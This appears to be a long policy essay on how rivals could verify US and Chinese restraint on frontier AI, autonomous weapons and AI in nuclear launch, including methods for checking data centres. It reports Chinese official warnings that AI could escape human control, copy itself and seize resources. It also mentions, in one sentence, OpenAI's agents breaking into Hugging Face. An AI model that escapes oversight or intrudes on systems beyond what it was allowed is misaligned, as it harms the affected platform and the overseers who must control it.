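A pause may be even harder to confirm than a project. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A blogger asked in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* how outsiders would know, since none had seen the original date or would see the new one. The blogger still believed there had been some delay, because Anthropic had also mentioned one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.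 A secret government laboratory doesn't file a prospectus, so outsiders would not have this evidence of a pause.

A state that holds back but keeps its data centres could reverse that decision in a day and train the model in the following weeks or months. A state that had never acquired the chips would probably need years, so its assurance would be more durable, but mainly because it couldn't go ahead.

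### Weapons that choose and attack alone

Autonomy can be a setting in a weapon. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that American warships have carried since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own. Its crew can also set it to require their approval, and the gun looks the same in either mode.

Satellites can photograph drone factories and test ranges, and spies can find out how many cameras and small processors an army has ordered. This evidence may show that a country could fight with autonomous drones, but not what the drones' software does when it finds a target. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small AI models may often be enough for a narrow military task, so controls on large data centres would not help much.

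Exercises can reveal more. If drones kept hitting moving targets while the army jammed its own radio links, nobody could have been approving each strike. But a foreign observer would have to be sure that the links were down, and an army could keep the ability secret by testing it indoors or in simulation. In a war, the other side can examine crashed drones and may find software for selecting targets. It would still not know whether an operator had approved the last attack unless a log survived the crash, and even then the log could show only that somebody had pressed a button.

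If the software is already on the drones, an army could abandon this kind of restraint in minutes, and enemy jamming would give it a strong reason to.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates how well states could check compliance with various kinds of AI agreement. For rules on AI weapons, it rates this ability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

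### AI in nuclear launch decisions

A president's decision to launch comes at the end of a long chain of radars, satellites, analysts and communication links. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described that chain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). American doctrine divides nuclear command into managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing forces. The Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for these tasks, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them.

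A promise to keep humans in control of launches most naturally covers the decision to launch. AI could still influence that decision through monitoring, for example if a model classified a blurred radar track as an incoming missile. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command. He thought its indirect use, in systems adjacent to the nuclear ones, was "all but certain", and warned that leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information they were seeing.

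Outsiders would probably not find such evidence even if it existed. They can watch command posts, communication aircraft and exercises, and read official doctrine, but they cannot see which software produced the information on a general's screen. The Soviet Union put a partly automatic system called Perimeter on duty in 1985. If its sensors indicated a nuclear attack and the leadership was out of contact, a few officers in a bunker could order a launch. The Western public did not learn of Perimeter until 1993, even though it needed its own bunkers, radio equipment and rockets. An AI model running on existing computers would need none of these.

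Governments tend to change nuclear systems slowly because a fault could be catastrophic, so replacing the people in a launch chain would probably take years of engineering and testing. But a commander could change procedure in a day by telling staff to pass on a model's warnings without checking them. If missiles appeared to be on their way, a president might have only minutes to decide and could do little except accept or reject the warning. The president would still make the decision, as promised, but would be relying almost entirely on AI.

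### Why missiles were easier to check

American satellites could count Soviet missile silos because silos are large, take a long time to dig and have no civilian use. AI has hardly any of these features. Banks, hospitals and armies can all use the same chips, and a model that helps a shop manage its deliveries may also help an army manage its ammunition.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technology has some civilian and some military use, yet governments have still managed to limit some of it. They argue that the two features of a technology that matter most are how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look much more closely. If the technology is used everywhere, close inspection also reveals a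 lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. Cooperation is hardest when both conditions hold.

AI fits that description better than almost any Cold War weapon, though how well it fits depends on the type of AI. Big training runs still happen in a fairly small number of buildings, most of them away from military bases, whereas targeting software is inside the weapons themselves.

### Inspections that reveal too much

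A government may refuse inspections because they could make it easier to attack, though its rivals usually conclude that it has something to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspectors who can confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state is tempted to attack.

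In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. If we leave out their discount for future benefits, the first state will keep its promise when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the agreement saves the two states together, compared with an arms race or a war. G is how much better off a state would be if it cheated successfully than if it were caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose, because the agreement ends if the other state either notices the attempt or sees the finished weapon. The right side is what the cheating state expects to gain.

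With invented figures of 10% for λ, 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, cheating is worth 5. If τ is 20%, the cheat risks losing only 2.8, so the promise fails. The promise holds once τ reaches about 44%, which may require inspectors on the ground. But if the inspectors would also learn where the command bunkers are, their government could gain, say, 12 by using that knowledge in an attack. The agreement saves only 10 in total, so however the two states divided the savings, one of them would do better without it.

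Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three sets of arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted them so it could be sure Germany stayed weak. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the largest warships, which spies could track without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

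Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, such as opposition from hawks. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks object mainly because the inspections on offer are too weak to catch cheating, and that they are weak because both sides fear what stronger ones would reveal. This probably explains some hawks' opposition better than others', since some wanted superiority and would have disliked a well-monitored limit too. Their model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Monitoring AI could easily raise one, because a data centre that complies with an agreement looks much like one that violates it, so agreements on AI may be harder to reach than the model suggests.

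In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals become more willing to accept limits when domestic politics is uncertain, such as during a change of leader. Governments that used to rely on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception choose intensive verification. If she is right, the informal understanding reached in Shenzhen is more likely to lead to light monitoring than to inspectors in command posts.

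The inspection dilemma is worst for weapons and nuclear command. An inspector who read a drone's targeting software could work out how to fool it, and one who studied the computers that carry launch orders might find a way to block those orders. No nuclear state is likely to take that risk to show that it is holding back on AI. Data centres hold valuable secrets too, since anyone who copied a finished model could use it straight away. But much of the recent research is on ways for inspectors to check what a data centre has done without seeing what is inside it.

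### Six ways to check a data centre

Baker and colleagues start from a system in which each government declares its large data centres and their uses. Inspectors then have to check whether the declared work took place and followed the rules, whether the declared data centres also did other work, and whether there are hidden data centres. A state that cheats will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own, so that one could catch what another missed.

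#### People

Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and spying immediately. In a whistleblower programme, employees would see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly in private, so they could safely report false declarations, perhaps for a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their answers. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants and intercept messages without the other government's permission.

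Governments have long used all these methods, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues think they are less suitable as the main support for an agreement. The methods may also get weaker as AI takes over more programming and research, because a secret project will need fewer engineers, though people will still have to build the data centre and give the orders.

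#### Sensors and network taps

Inspectors could attach meters to the chips and compare the power they use with the work their owner has declared. For example, if a data centre has 10,000 chips and the meters show that they were all busy for 90 days, they did 900,000 chip-days of work. If the owner's declared training runs account for only 700,000, the owner must explain the other 200,000. To check that the declared runs were real, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of them on computers they trust and see whether the results match.

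This method isn't very precise. If the meters could be off by 5%, inspectors in a country with a million chips could miss the work of 50,000, which is more than the 30,000 H100s in the earlier example. Researchers also need better ways to spot faked records and predict how much power a given job should use.

Network taps would record random samples of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would check that the samples matched the work the state had declared. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. Both sides would also have to examine every tap and meter, in case the other had turned it into a tool for spying or sabotage.

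Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. This seems optimistic for a whole country because, as Baker and colleagues point out, accurate checks could need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

#### The chips themselves

AI chips could sign a tamper-proof record of everything they ran, which would give inspectors the clearest view. Part of the technology already exists. Some of the newest chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined each kept their own data private in this way. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the approach widely today for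 commercial models.

He would not trust it with state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist a great power. Baker and colleagues are also wary, noting that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security device in 2020 and that researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip after making it, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

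Harack and colleagues estimate that new security features would take several years to reach enough of the world's chips. They suggest that, in the meantime, two rivals build and guard a neutral data centre together. Each government's own chips or network equipment would produce a short code, like a fingerprint, for every piece of work. The government would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where a computer would confirm that it matched the code, check it against the rules and report only whether it passed.

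#### Hidden data centres

Sensors and signed records are no use in a building that inspectors do not know about. To find such buildings, inspectors could track chips from the factory to the scrapyard by checking a random sample, though many chips already in use would be hard to trace. Satellite images, company accounts and equipment suppliers' records would also help. Inspectors could also borrow methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which puts tamper-evident cameras in nuclear plants and checks the plants' designs for hidden rooms. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines what each of the agency's methods could offer.

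#### How long would it take?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. In April 2026, Harack wrote that a robust system still needed a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Baker and colleagues list the unsolved problems without estimating how many years it would take to solve them. They also found that most of those problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025, so the five years of serious effort may not have begun.

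These estimates are expert judgments about systems that nobody has built at full scale or tested against a determined government. Harack and colleagues did assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites and algorithms improve quickly. But if algorithms improve that fast, any fixed limit on computing will eventually stop working. Baker and colleagues accept this, and say that verification could at best be used to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare for others to catch up.

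Almost none of this technology would help inspectors check drones or nuclear command, where they would have to rely mostly on people willing to talk, such as a drone operator or launch officer.

### Evidence for each claim

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, sorts methods by how much cooperation they need from the state under suspicion. The table sorts evidence for the three claims in a similar way, and adds the evidence that even a cooperative rival could probably never supply.

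| Claim | Available now | Obtainable by agreement | Unlikely ever to be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is not trying to build AI far beyond human ability | Chip sales, power use, satellite images of large data centres, tests of released models, leaks from staff | Declared training runs that inspectors can check, meters and network taps, interviews, protected whistleblowers | Proof of what its leaders want, or that no small hidden team has found a way to do it with far fewer chips |
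| It does not let weapons choose and attack targets alone | Drone production, test ranges, some exercises, wreckage from wars | Demonstrations, interviews with operators, logs of who approved past strikes | Proof that every drone will run the same software in a war as it did in front of inspectors |
| It keeps AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Official doctrine, visible command posts, some exercises, occasional defectors | A written account of who must approve a launch, talks between officers about which warning systems use AI | Full access to command software, or proof of how far a leader would rely on AI in a crisis |

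## Do the rivals' actions match what is said of their restraint in AI?

A government that cannot inspect a rival's command posts or laboratories can still compare what the rival's leaders say with what its officers write, its army buys and its companies build. For China, the result varies by claim. It has done nothing visible that contradicts its promise about nuclear launch. Its diplomats have worded their position on autonomous weapons so that it rules out very little. Its leaders have called for human control of the most advanced AI but have not promised to hold back from building it.

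### Nuclear launch

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. Neither did that summer. China was pressing the other nuclear powers to match its own promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and in July it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

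In November 2024, Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had earlier refused to agree to this, and an analyst might have concluded that it wanted to keep the option of automating a launch. The refusal probably had more to do with China's dislike of American arms control proposals than with any plan for its missiles.

The Lima sentence, which China accepted, is also narrower than the 2022 promise, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not "informing" that decision. If China left AI to interpret warnings, it would arguably breach only the 2022 wording, which it never accepted.

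The two governments have made no joint statement as specific since. In a defence law of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but this binds only the United States. Xi, Trump and Putin issued a declaration on nuclear war in November 2026, but it left out AI, so China's most precise commitment is now two years old.

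China traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so a launch would have required many people to act. It is now moving towards being able to fire before an enemy's missiles land. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power described satellites that can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of its launch and get a warning to a command centre a few minutes later. The United States and Russia have had such systems for decades, and China does not break its Lima promise by copying them. But the change would make its leaders more dependent on warning software, which the promise did not cover.

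Russia has not joined the Western commitment. Even the Soviet Perimeter system would arguably have met a promise to keep humans in the launch decision, because it left the final order to a few officers in a bunker. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so the torpedo would have to steer itself, possibly for days. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it reaches its target in about half an hour. A Russian president could keep a promise like the one made in Lima by personally ordering a Poseidon launch, yet have no control over the weapon for most of its journey.

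### Weapons that choose and attack alone

In April 2018 Chinese diplomats in Geneva called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under their definition, such a weapon had to be lethal, operate without any human intervention during the whole process, be impossible to stop once started, attack indiscriminately, and learn by itself until it exceeded what humans expected of it.

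Hardly any army would want a weapon that met this definition. A drone that hunts tanks on its own and kills their crews without human approval would fall outside it if its operator could switch the drone off. In 2022 China used much the same features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and classed the rest as "acceptable" as long as humans kept control of them. China could fully honour this position and still buy almost any autonomous weapon now on the market.

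Chinese officials continue to urge caution. In September 2026 Sun Lei, a Chinese envoy to the United Nations, asked governments to be careful with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But China has been reluctant to sign agreements. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, it declined to endorse principles on military AI that the United States endorsed. At the next such summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but China and the United States did not.

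#### What Chinese officers write and buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects wars to become "intelligentised", with armies using AI in almost everything they do, from supply to command. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) quotes a senior executive of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, who told a Beijing conference in 2018 that on future battlefields "there will be no people fighting". He expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025. He had a commercial interest in this forecast, which was at best premature.

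Other Chinese military writers are much less enthusiastic. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 59 articles by Chinese defence experts and found that many of them worried the PLA lacked good data, reliable networks and AI systems its officers could trust. These worries are reasons to hold back for now, but unlike a moral objection, they would disappear if the systems improved.

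Procurement records show what China's military, the PLA, wants to buy, but not whether the equipment works or whether commanders would let it shoot without permission. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI-related contracts that PLA units and state arms companies awarded in 2020. The largest group, about a third, was for autonomous vehicles, particularly aircraft and underwater craft. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Reuters, 2025) drew on tenders, patents and research papers to report that the PLA was seeking robot dogs that scout in packs and drone swarms that track targets with little human help. The most sensitive contracts are presumably secret, so the published ones may understate what the PLA is buying.

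In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, American intelligence agencies described China as the most capable competitor of the United States in AI. Because this judgment is about capability, it doesn't support officials' claims that China will, or won't, keep a person involved in every attack.

There is no public evidence that China has broken its word on autonomous weapons, but it has promised so little and fights so rarely that there could hardly be any. New UN rules on these weapons may provide a better test. On 21 November 2026, the day after Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting the rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not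 decided whether it will be binding. The conference works by consensus, so China, Russia and the United States all allowed the decision.

The rivals have given up little so far, since none has yet accepted a rule. We should learn more from the drafting. If Chinese negotiators insist that a weapon must have all five features before any rule applies, they will protect the PLA's freedom to use nearly everything it is buying. They would give up some of that freedom by accepting a rule that covers a tank-hunting drone with an off switch.

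### AI far beyond human ability

On 24 September 2026, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Xi then stood beside him and called on both countries to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*.

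The two statements may not conflict, because Xi could want companies to keep control of their models without wanting to negotiate limits with the United States. He did not ask anyone to slow down. But Trump's sentence was another secondhand account, like Bessent's after Shenzhen, and nobody could check it against a Chinese text.

After the talks, Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like calling AI "super intelligence". When asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" and neither confirmed nor denied his account, The Straits Times reported in *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. If Chinese diplomats would not contradict Trump over a name, their failure to contradict an American official's more important claim is poor evidence that they agree with it.

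#### What Chinese officials fear

Chinese concern about losing control of AI is older than the summits. The Straits Times traced it to a safety framework that China's internet regulator oversaw in September 2024. According to the framework, future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

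The most striking warning appeared on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, in an article on AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading journal of theory. The author, who signed as Qing Yuan, wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", the author added, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. In the same paragraph, the author warned that armies were deploying autonomous combat platforms faster and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

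According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers thought it might be only the journal's own view. The Chinese phrase can also be read more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, and the author did not call for slowing down. He mainly wanted better technical standards and more coordination, and he blamed unnamed countries for damaging trust with export controls and exclusive clubs.

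Earlier articles on the journal's website were explicit about speed. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a commentary signed Zhong Yan treated loss of control as a real risk but said the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI. Another *Qiushi* commentary that month quoted Xi's wish that AI be a fine horse that runs fast and steadily, and added that stability without speed is stagnation.

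Some Chinese scientists want to go slower. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) included an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the heading "Better slow than sorry". The interviewer was a commentator for *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, so Chinese editors are evidently allowed to print the idea, although it is not the government's policy.

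Chinese officials also use the word "control" in their own sense. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long warning about AI in September 2026, with hostile propaganda and threats to China's political system at the top of his list. When Xi speaks of keeping AI "under human control", an American reader may think of a machine escaping from its makers, while a Chinese security official may think first of a chatbot that spreads rumours about the leadership. Both would want controls, but a government could address the official's worry by censoring its models, without limiting how capable they become.

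The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for measures that would slow China's AI progress and widen the American lead. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" would make cooperation harder, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. Guo was objecting to a plan to hold China back, which is different from denying that AI is dangerous.

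#### What Chinese laboratories are building

In the past year Chinese companies have talked openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". In June the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* described Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this field.

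Some Chinese developers were doing work similar to recursive self-improvement earlier, without using the term. Qian's 2026 article *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives two examples. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that fed records of its own work back into its training and discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither announcement mentioned recursive self-improvement, so an analyst searching for the American phrase would have missed both. Qian doubts that the developers were hiding anything, because automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about the future.

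### Different races, or the same one?

Analysts who accept these facts still disagree about what China is trying to do. In April 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They want to put AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He thinks China is running several races at once: to make models cheaper to run, to spread them around the world and to build them into robots. Gregory Kulacki makes a similar case in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*.

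The Wire China, a business magazine, calls it a misconception that China is not "AGI-pilled" (slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything). The magazine says analysts mistook Beijing's interest in economic growth for proof that it had no interest in AGI.

Evidence from official Chinese sources is mixed on whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to "explore pathways" towards AGI, listed separately from building general-purpose models. In April 2025, a professor who believes machines must learn by acting in the physical world briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, at a meeting chaired by Xi. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and the government's targets for 2026 are mostly about deployment. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

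That seems closer to the evidence than Chan's unqualified statement about policymakers' goals, which he made a month after the plan called for them to explore AGI. He may still be right about their priorities, and he acknowledged that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI.

China's companies are the bigger difficulty for an official who wants to assure the public that China is holding back. Xi's government has a long record of imposing its will on technology firms and could order Zhipu to stop work on self-training models, but it has given no sign that it will. It is not showing restraint if it lets companies pursue this work and funds laboratories that do similar work, even if its own ministers care more about factory robots.

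#### Restraint or a lack of chips

China's best models trail America's by several months, in large part because China has less computing power. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four biggest American cloud companies plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. American export controls keep the best chips and the machines for making them out of China.

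China's lag in AI is weak evidence of restraint. If China wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible but lacked the chips, it would probably look much as it does now. Its companies would work on efficiency because they had to, and its officials would emphasise uses of AI that need less computing. China would do many of the same things if it had chosen not to race.

China's drive to make its own chips is a little more informative. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project. Chinese chips took nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. Chinese factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within a year or two. A government that meant to hold back on AI would have less need for its own chips, but it would still need some for uses such as hospitals and robots.

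The Party's writers do not present the shortage as a choice. In *Red Flag Manuscript*, a journal from the same publisher as *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei wrote in June 2026 that China's main technical bottleneck was its dependence on others for high-end training chips. He wanted China to move from following to leading, but he also hoped it would stop copying the West's habit of adding ever more computing power.

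A shortage of computing power may also have shaped what Chinese researchers believe. Qian suggests that companies short of it have good reason to favour theories in which robots and real-world experience matter more. If they adopted those theories partly because they had few chips, they could change their minds when they have more. A forecast based on their present views would then fail, even if they hold those views sincerely.

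What happens as the shortage eases could help separate the two explanations. Suppose Chinese companies get twice as many chips next year. If they use nearly all the extra chips to serve customers, Chan's reading will look more plausible. If they use most of them to train larger models and automate research, it will look as though the shortage had held them back. Outsiders may struggle to tell how the chips are being used.

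### The claim that China was racing

Officials can also be wrong when they say a rival is not holding back. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its first recommendation. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

The journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed the commission's report soon afterwards and found almost no evidence for this. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), he argued that the report contained basic errors about the technology and showed a government eager to lead in AI generally, which nobody disputed. A country can want the world's best AI industry without running a crash programme to build AI smarter than any human.

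Language may have added to the confusion, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian thinks readers could safely assume this weaker meaning when Beijing used the term in 2017, but no longer can. An American who read the older documents in translation might have seen an ambition to build AGI that Beijing had not expressed.

Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the American military. Palantir and another AI contractor, Scale AI, had been urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Helberg may well have believed what he said, but he had something to gain from saying it, much as the US Air Force did when it gave the highest estimates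 of Soviet missiles.

Two years later, Chinese companies are openly pursuing self-improving models, so the claim looks more plausible than it did, though the 2024 evidence for it is no stronger. Alarm about a rival can also help bring about the behavior people fear. Chan told Congress that American chip controls pushed China into its enormous effort to make chips domestically. An American Manhattan Project for AGI might have persuaded Beijing, which was only curious about AGI, that it must not come second.

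### Do Russia and China have stronger motives?

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that America's rivals will not hold back on what they call empowered military AI, meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. They give three motives for Russia and China: shrinking populations, a wish to control their own armies, and fear of the United States. They also think human judgment is too slow for future wars, and quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

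The population argument is weaker for China than it sounds. About 16 million people were born there in 2008 and are now reaching military age. The PLA has around 2 million people in total, so it will not run out of recruits soon. Births had fallen to about 9.5 million by 2024, but those children will not turn 18 until 2042. Russia has a more pressing problem because hundreds of thousands of its men have been killed or wounded in Ukraine.

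Even a real shortage of soldiers is mainly a reason to buy machines that need fewer people. If one operator approves the attacks of 20 drones, the military saves almost as many soldiers as it would if the drones needed no approval. The United States has had trouble recruiting too, and its army missed its 2022 target by about 15,000 soldiers.

Hill and Gerras argue that a dictator may fear his own officers and prefer weapons that cannot mutiny. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group marched on Moscow, and Xi has removed many of his senior generals. But a leader who distrusts generals may also distrust software and the engineers who write it, and fear that foreign spies might tamper with it. Chen Yixin's warnings show how readily Chinese security officials see AI as a threat to the Party.

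A leader like that would probably want AI that sends more information to the centre and lets him supervise his commanders more closely, which is different from letting weapons decide for themselves. Hill and Gerras treat the two as one when they write that autonomous systems would increase central control. That would be true only if the systems did what the centre wanted.

Hill and Gerras's most convincing argument is about China's fear of the United States. If Chinese leaders expect American weapons to act faster than people can, they have a reason to build the same, whatever their scruples. Mint reported that Chen Yixin pointed to the use of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran as a sign of how quickly warfare was changing. But this motive depends on what the United States does. Hill and Gerras conclude that America should lead in developing such systems, and following that advice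 would strengthen the fear they expect to drive China.

The war in Ukraine supports their point about speed better than their point about dictatorships. Jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, so both armies have given drones more autonomy. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself using a small Nvidia computer. Ukraine, a democracy, has fitted drones with software that can finish an attack after the link is lost.

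Hill and Gerras's article is about motives and contains no evidence of a Chinese decision, though they may be right about what China will do. They identify some benefits and assume that Chinese leaders will find them irresistible, much as the analysts who were wrong about Cuba correctly identified a serious drawback and assumed it would stop Khrushchev. Hill and Gerras accept that arms control could still prevent the worst kind of race, even if it cannot stop countries from developing the weapons.

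### The United States as Beijing might see it

A Chinese analyst who had to judge American restraint would face the same problems, but with much more to read.

On nuclear launch, the analyst would find a promise and a law, and nothing visible that contradicts either. On advanced AI, President Trump has publicly rejected restraint. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that two days after Xi's visit to the White House, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would rather not cooperate with China, because "we're leading by a lot". In Shenzhen in November, Interfax-Ukraine reported, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed anything that could control or restrain AI and would not let it happen. In the same speech he called for great care with AI's "bad elements", and on the same trip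 he promised joint guardrails with Xi. The analyst would therefore have to decide which of these remarks was policy.

American companies' actions would be easier to interpret. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic already use their best models to help train the next ones.

#### What the Pentagon's rules allow

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. Senior officials must review certain kinds of weapon before the military develops them and again before it fields them, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon that picks its own targets can pass the review if the officials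 think a person used enough judgment in designing and deploying it.

Beijing could object to "appropriate" for the same reason Washington objects to China's five features. The American rule is more useful in one respect, because it is public, sets up a procedure and names the people responsible. But it restrains the United States only as much as those people want it to.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, whose models it was using, to accept any lawful military use of them. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the military had no wish to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but the Pentagon rejected the company's terms, and Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not dictate military policy,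 which is a reasonable position. A Chinese analyst would still notice that officials stated the restraint in public but would not sign a contract that bound them to it more firmly.

The Pentagon is also reorganising for this kind of war. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together, and an internal memo of 30 November 2026 set 1 October 2027 as its start date, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Ten days before the memo, Bessent said on television that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The two are consistent, because he was speaking about use and the memo concerns organisation. But if the PLA had announced a command with that name ten days after Shenzhen, many people in Washington would have said that Xi never meant to keep his word.

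#### What an approval button proves

American officials often answer such suspicions by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, but the US Army's experience shows that this can be a weak safeguard. In March 2003 a Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had misclassified the jet as an enemy missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and a British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the army for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation turns operators into supervisors, and that people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right.

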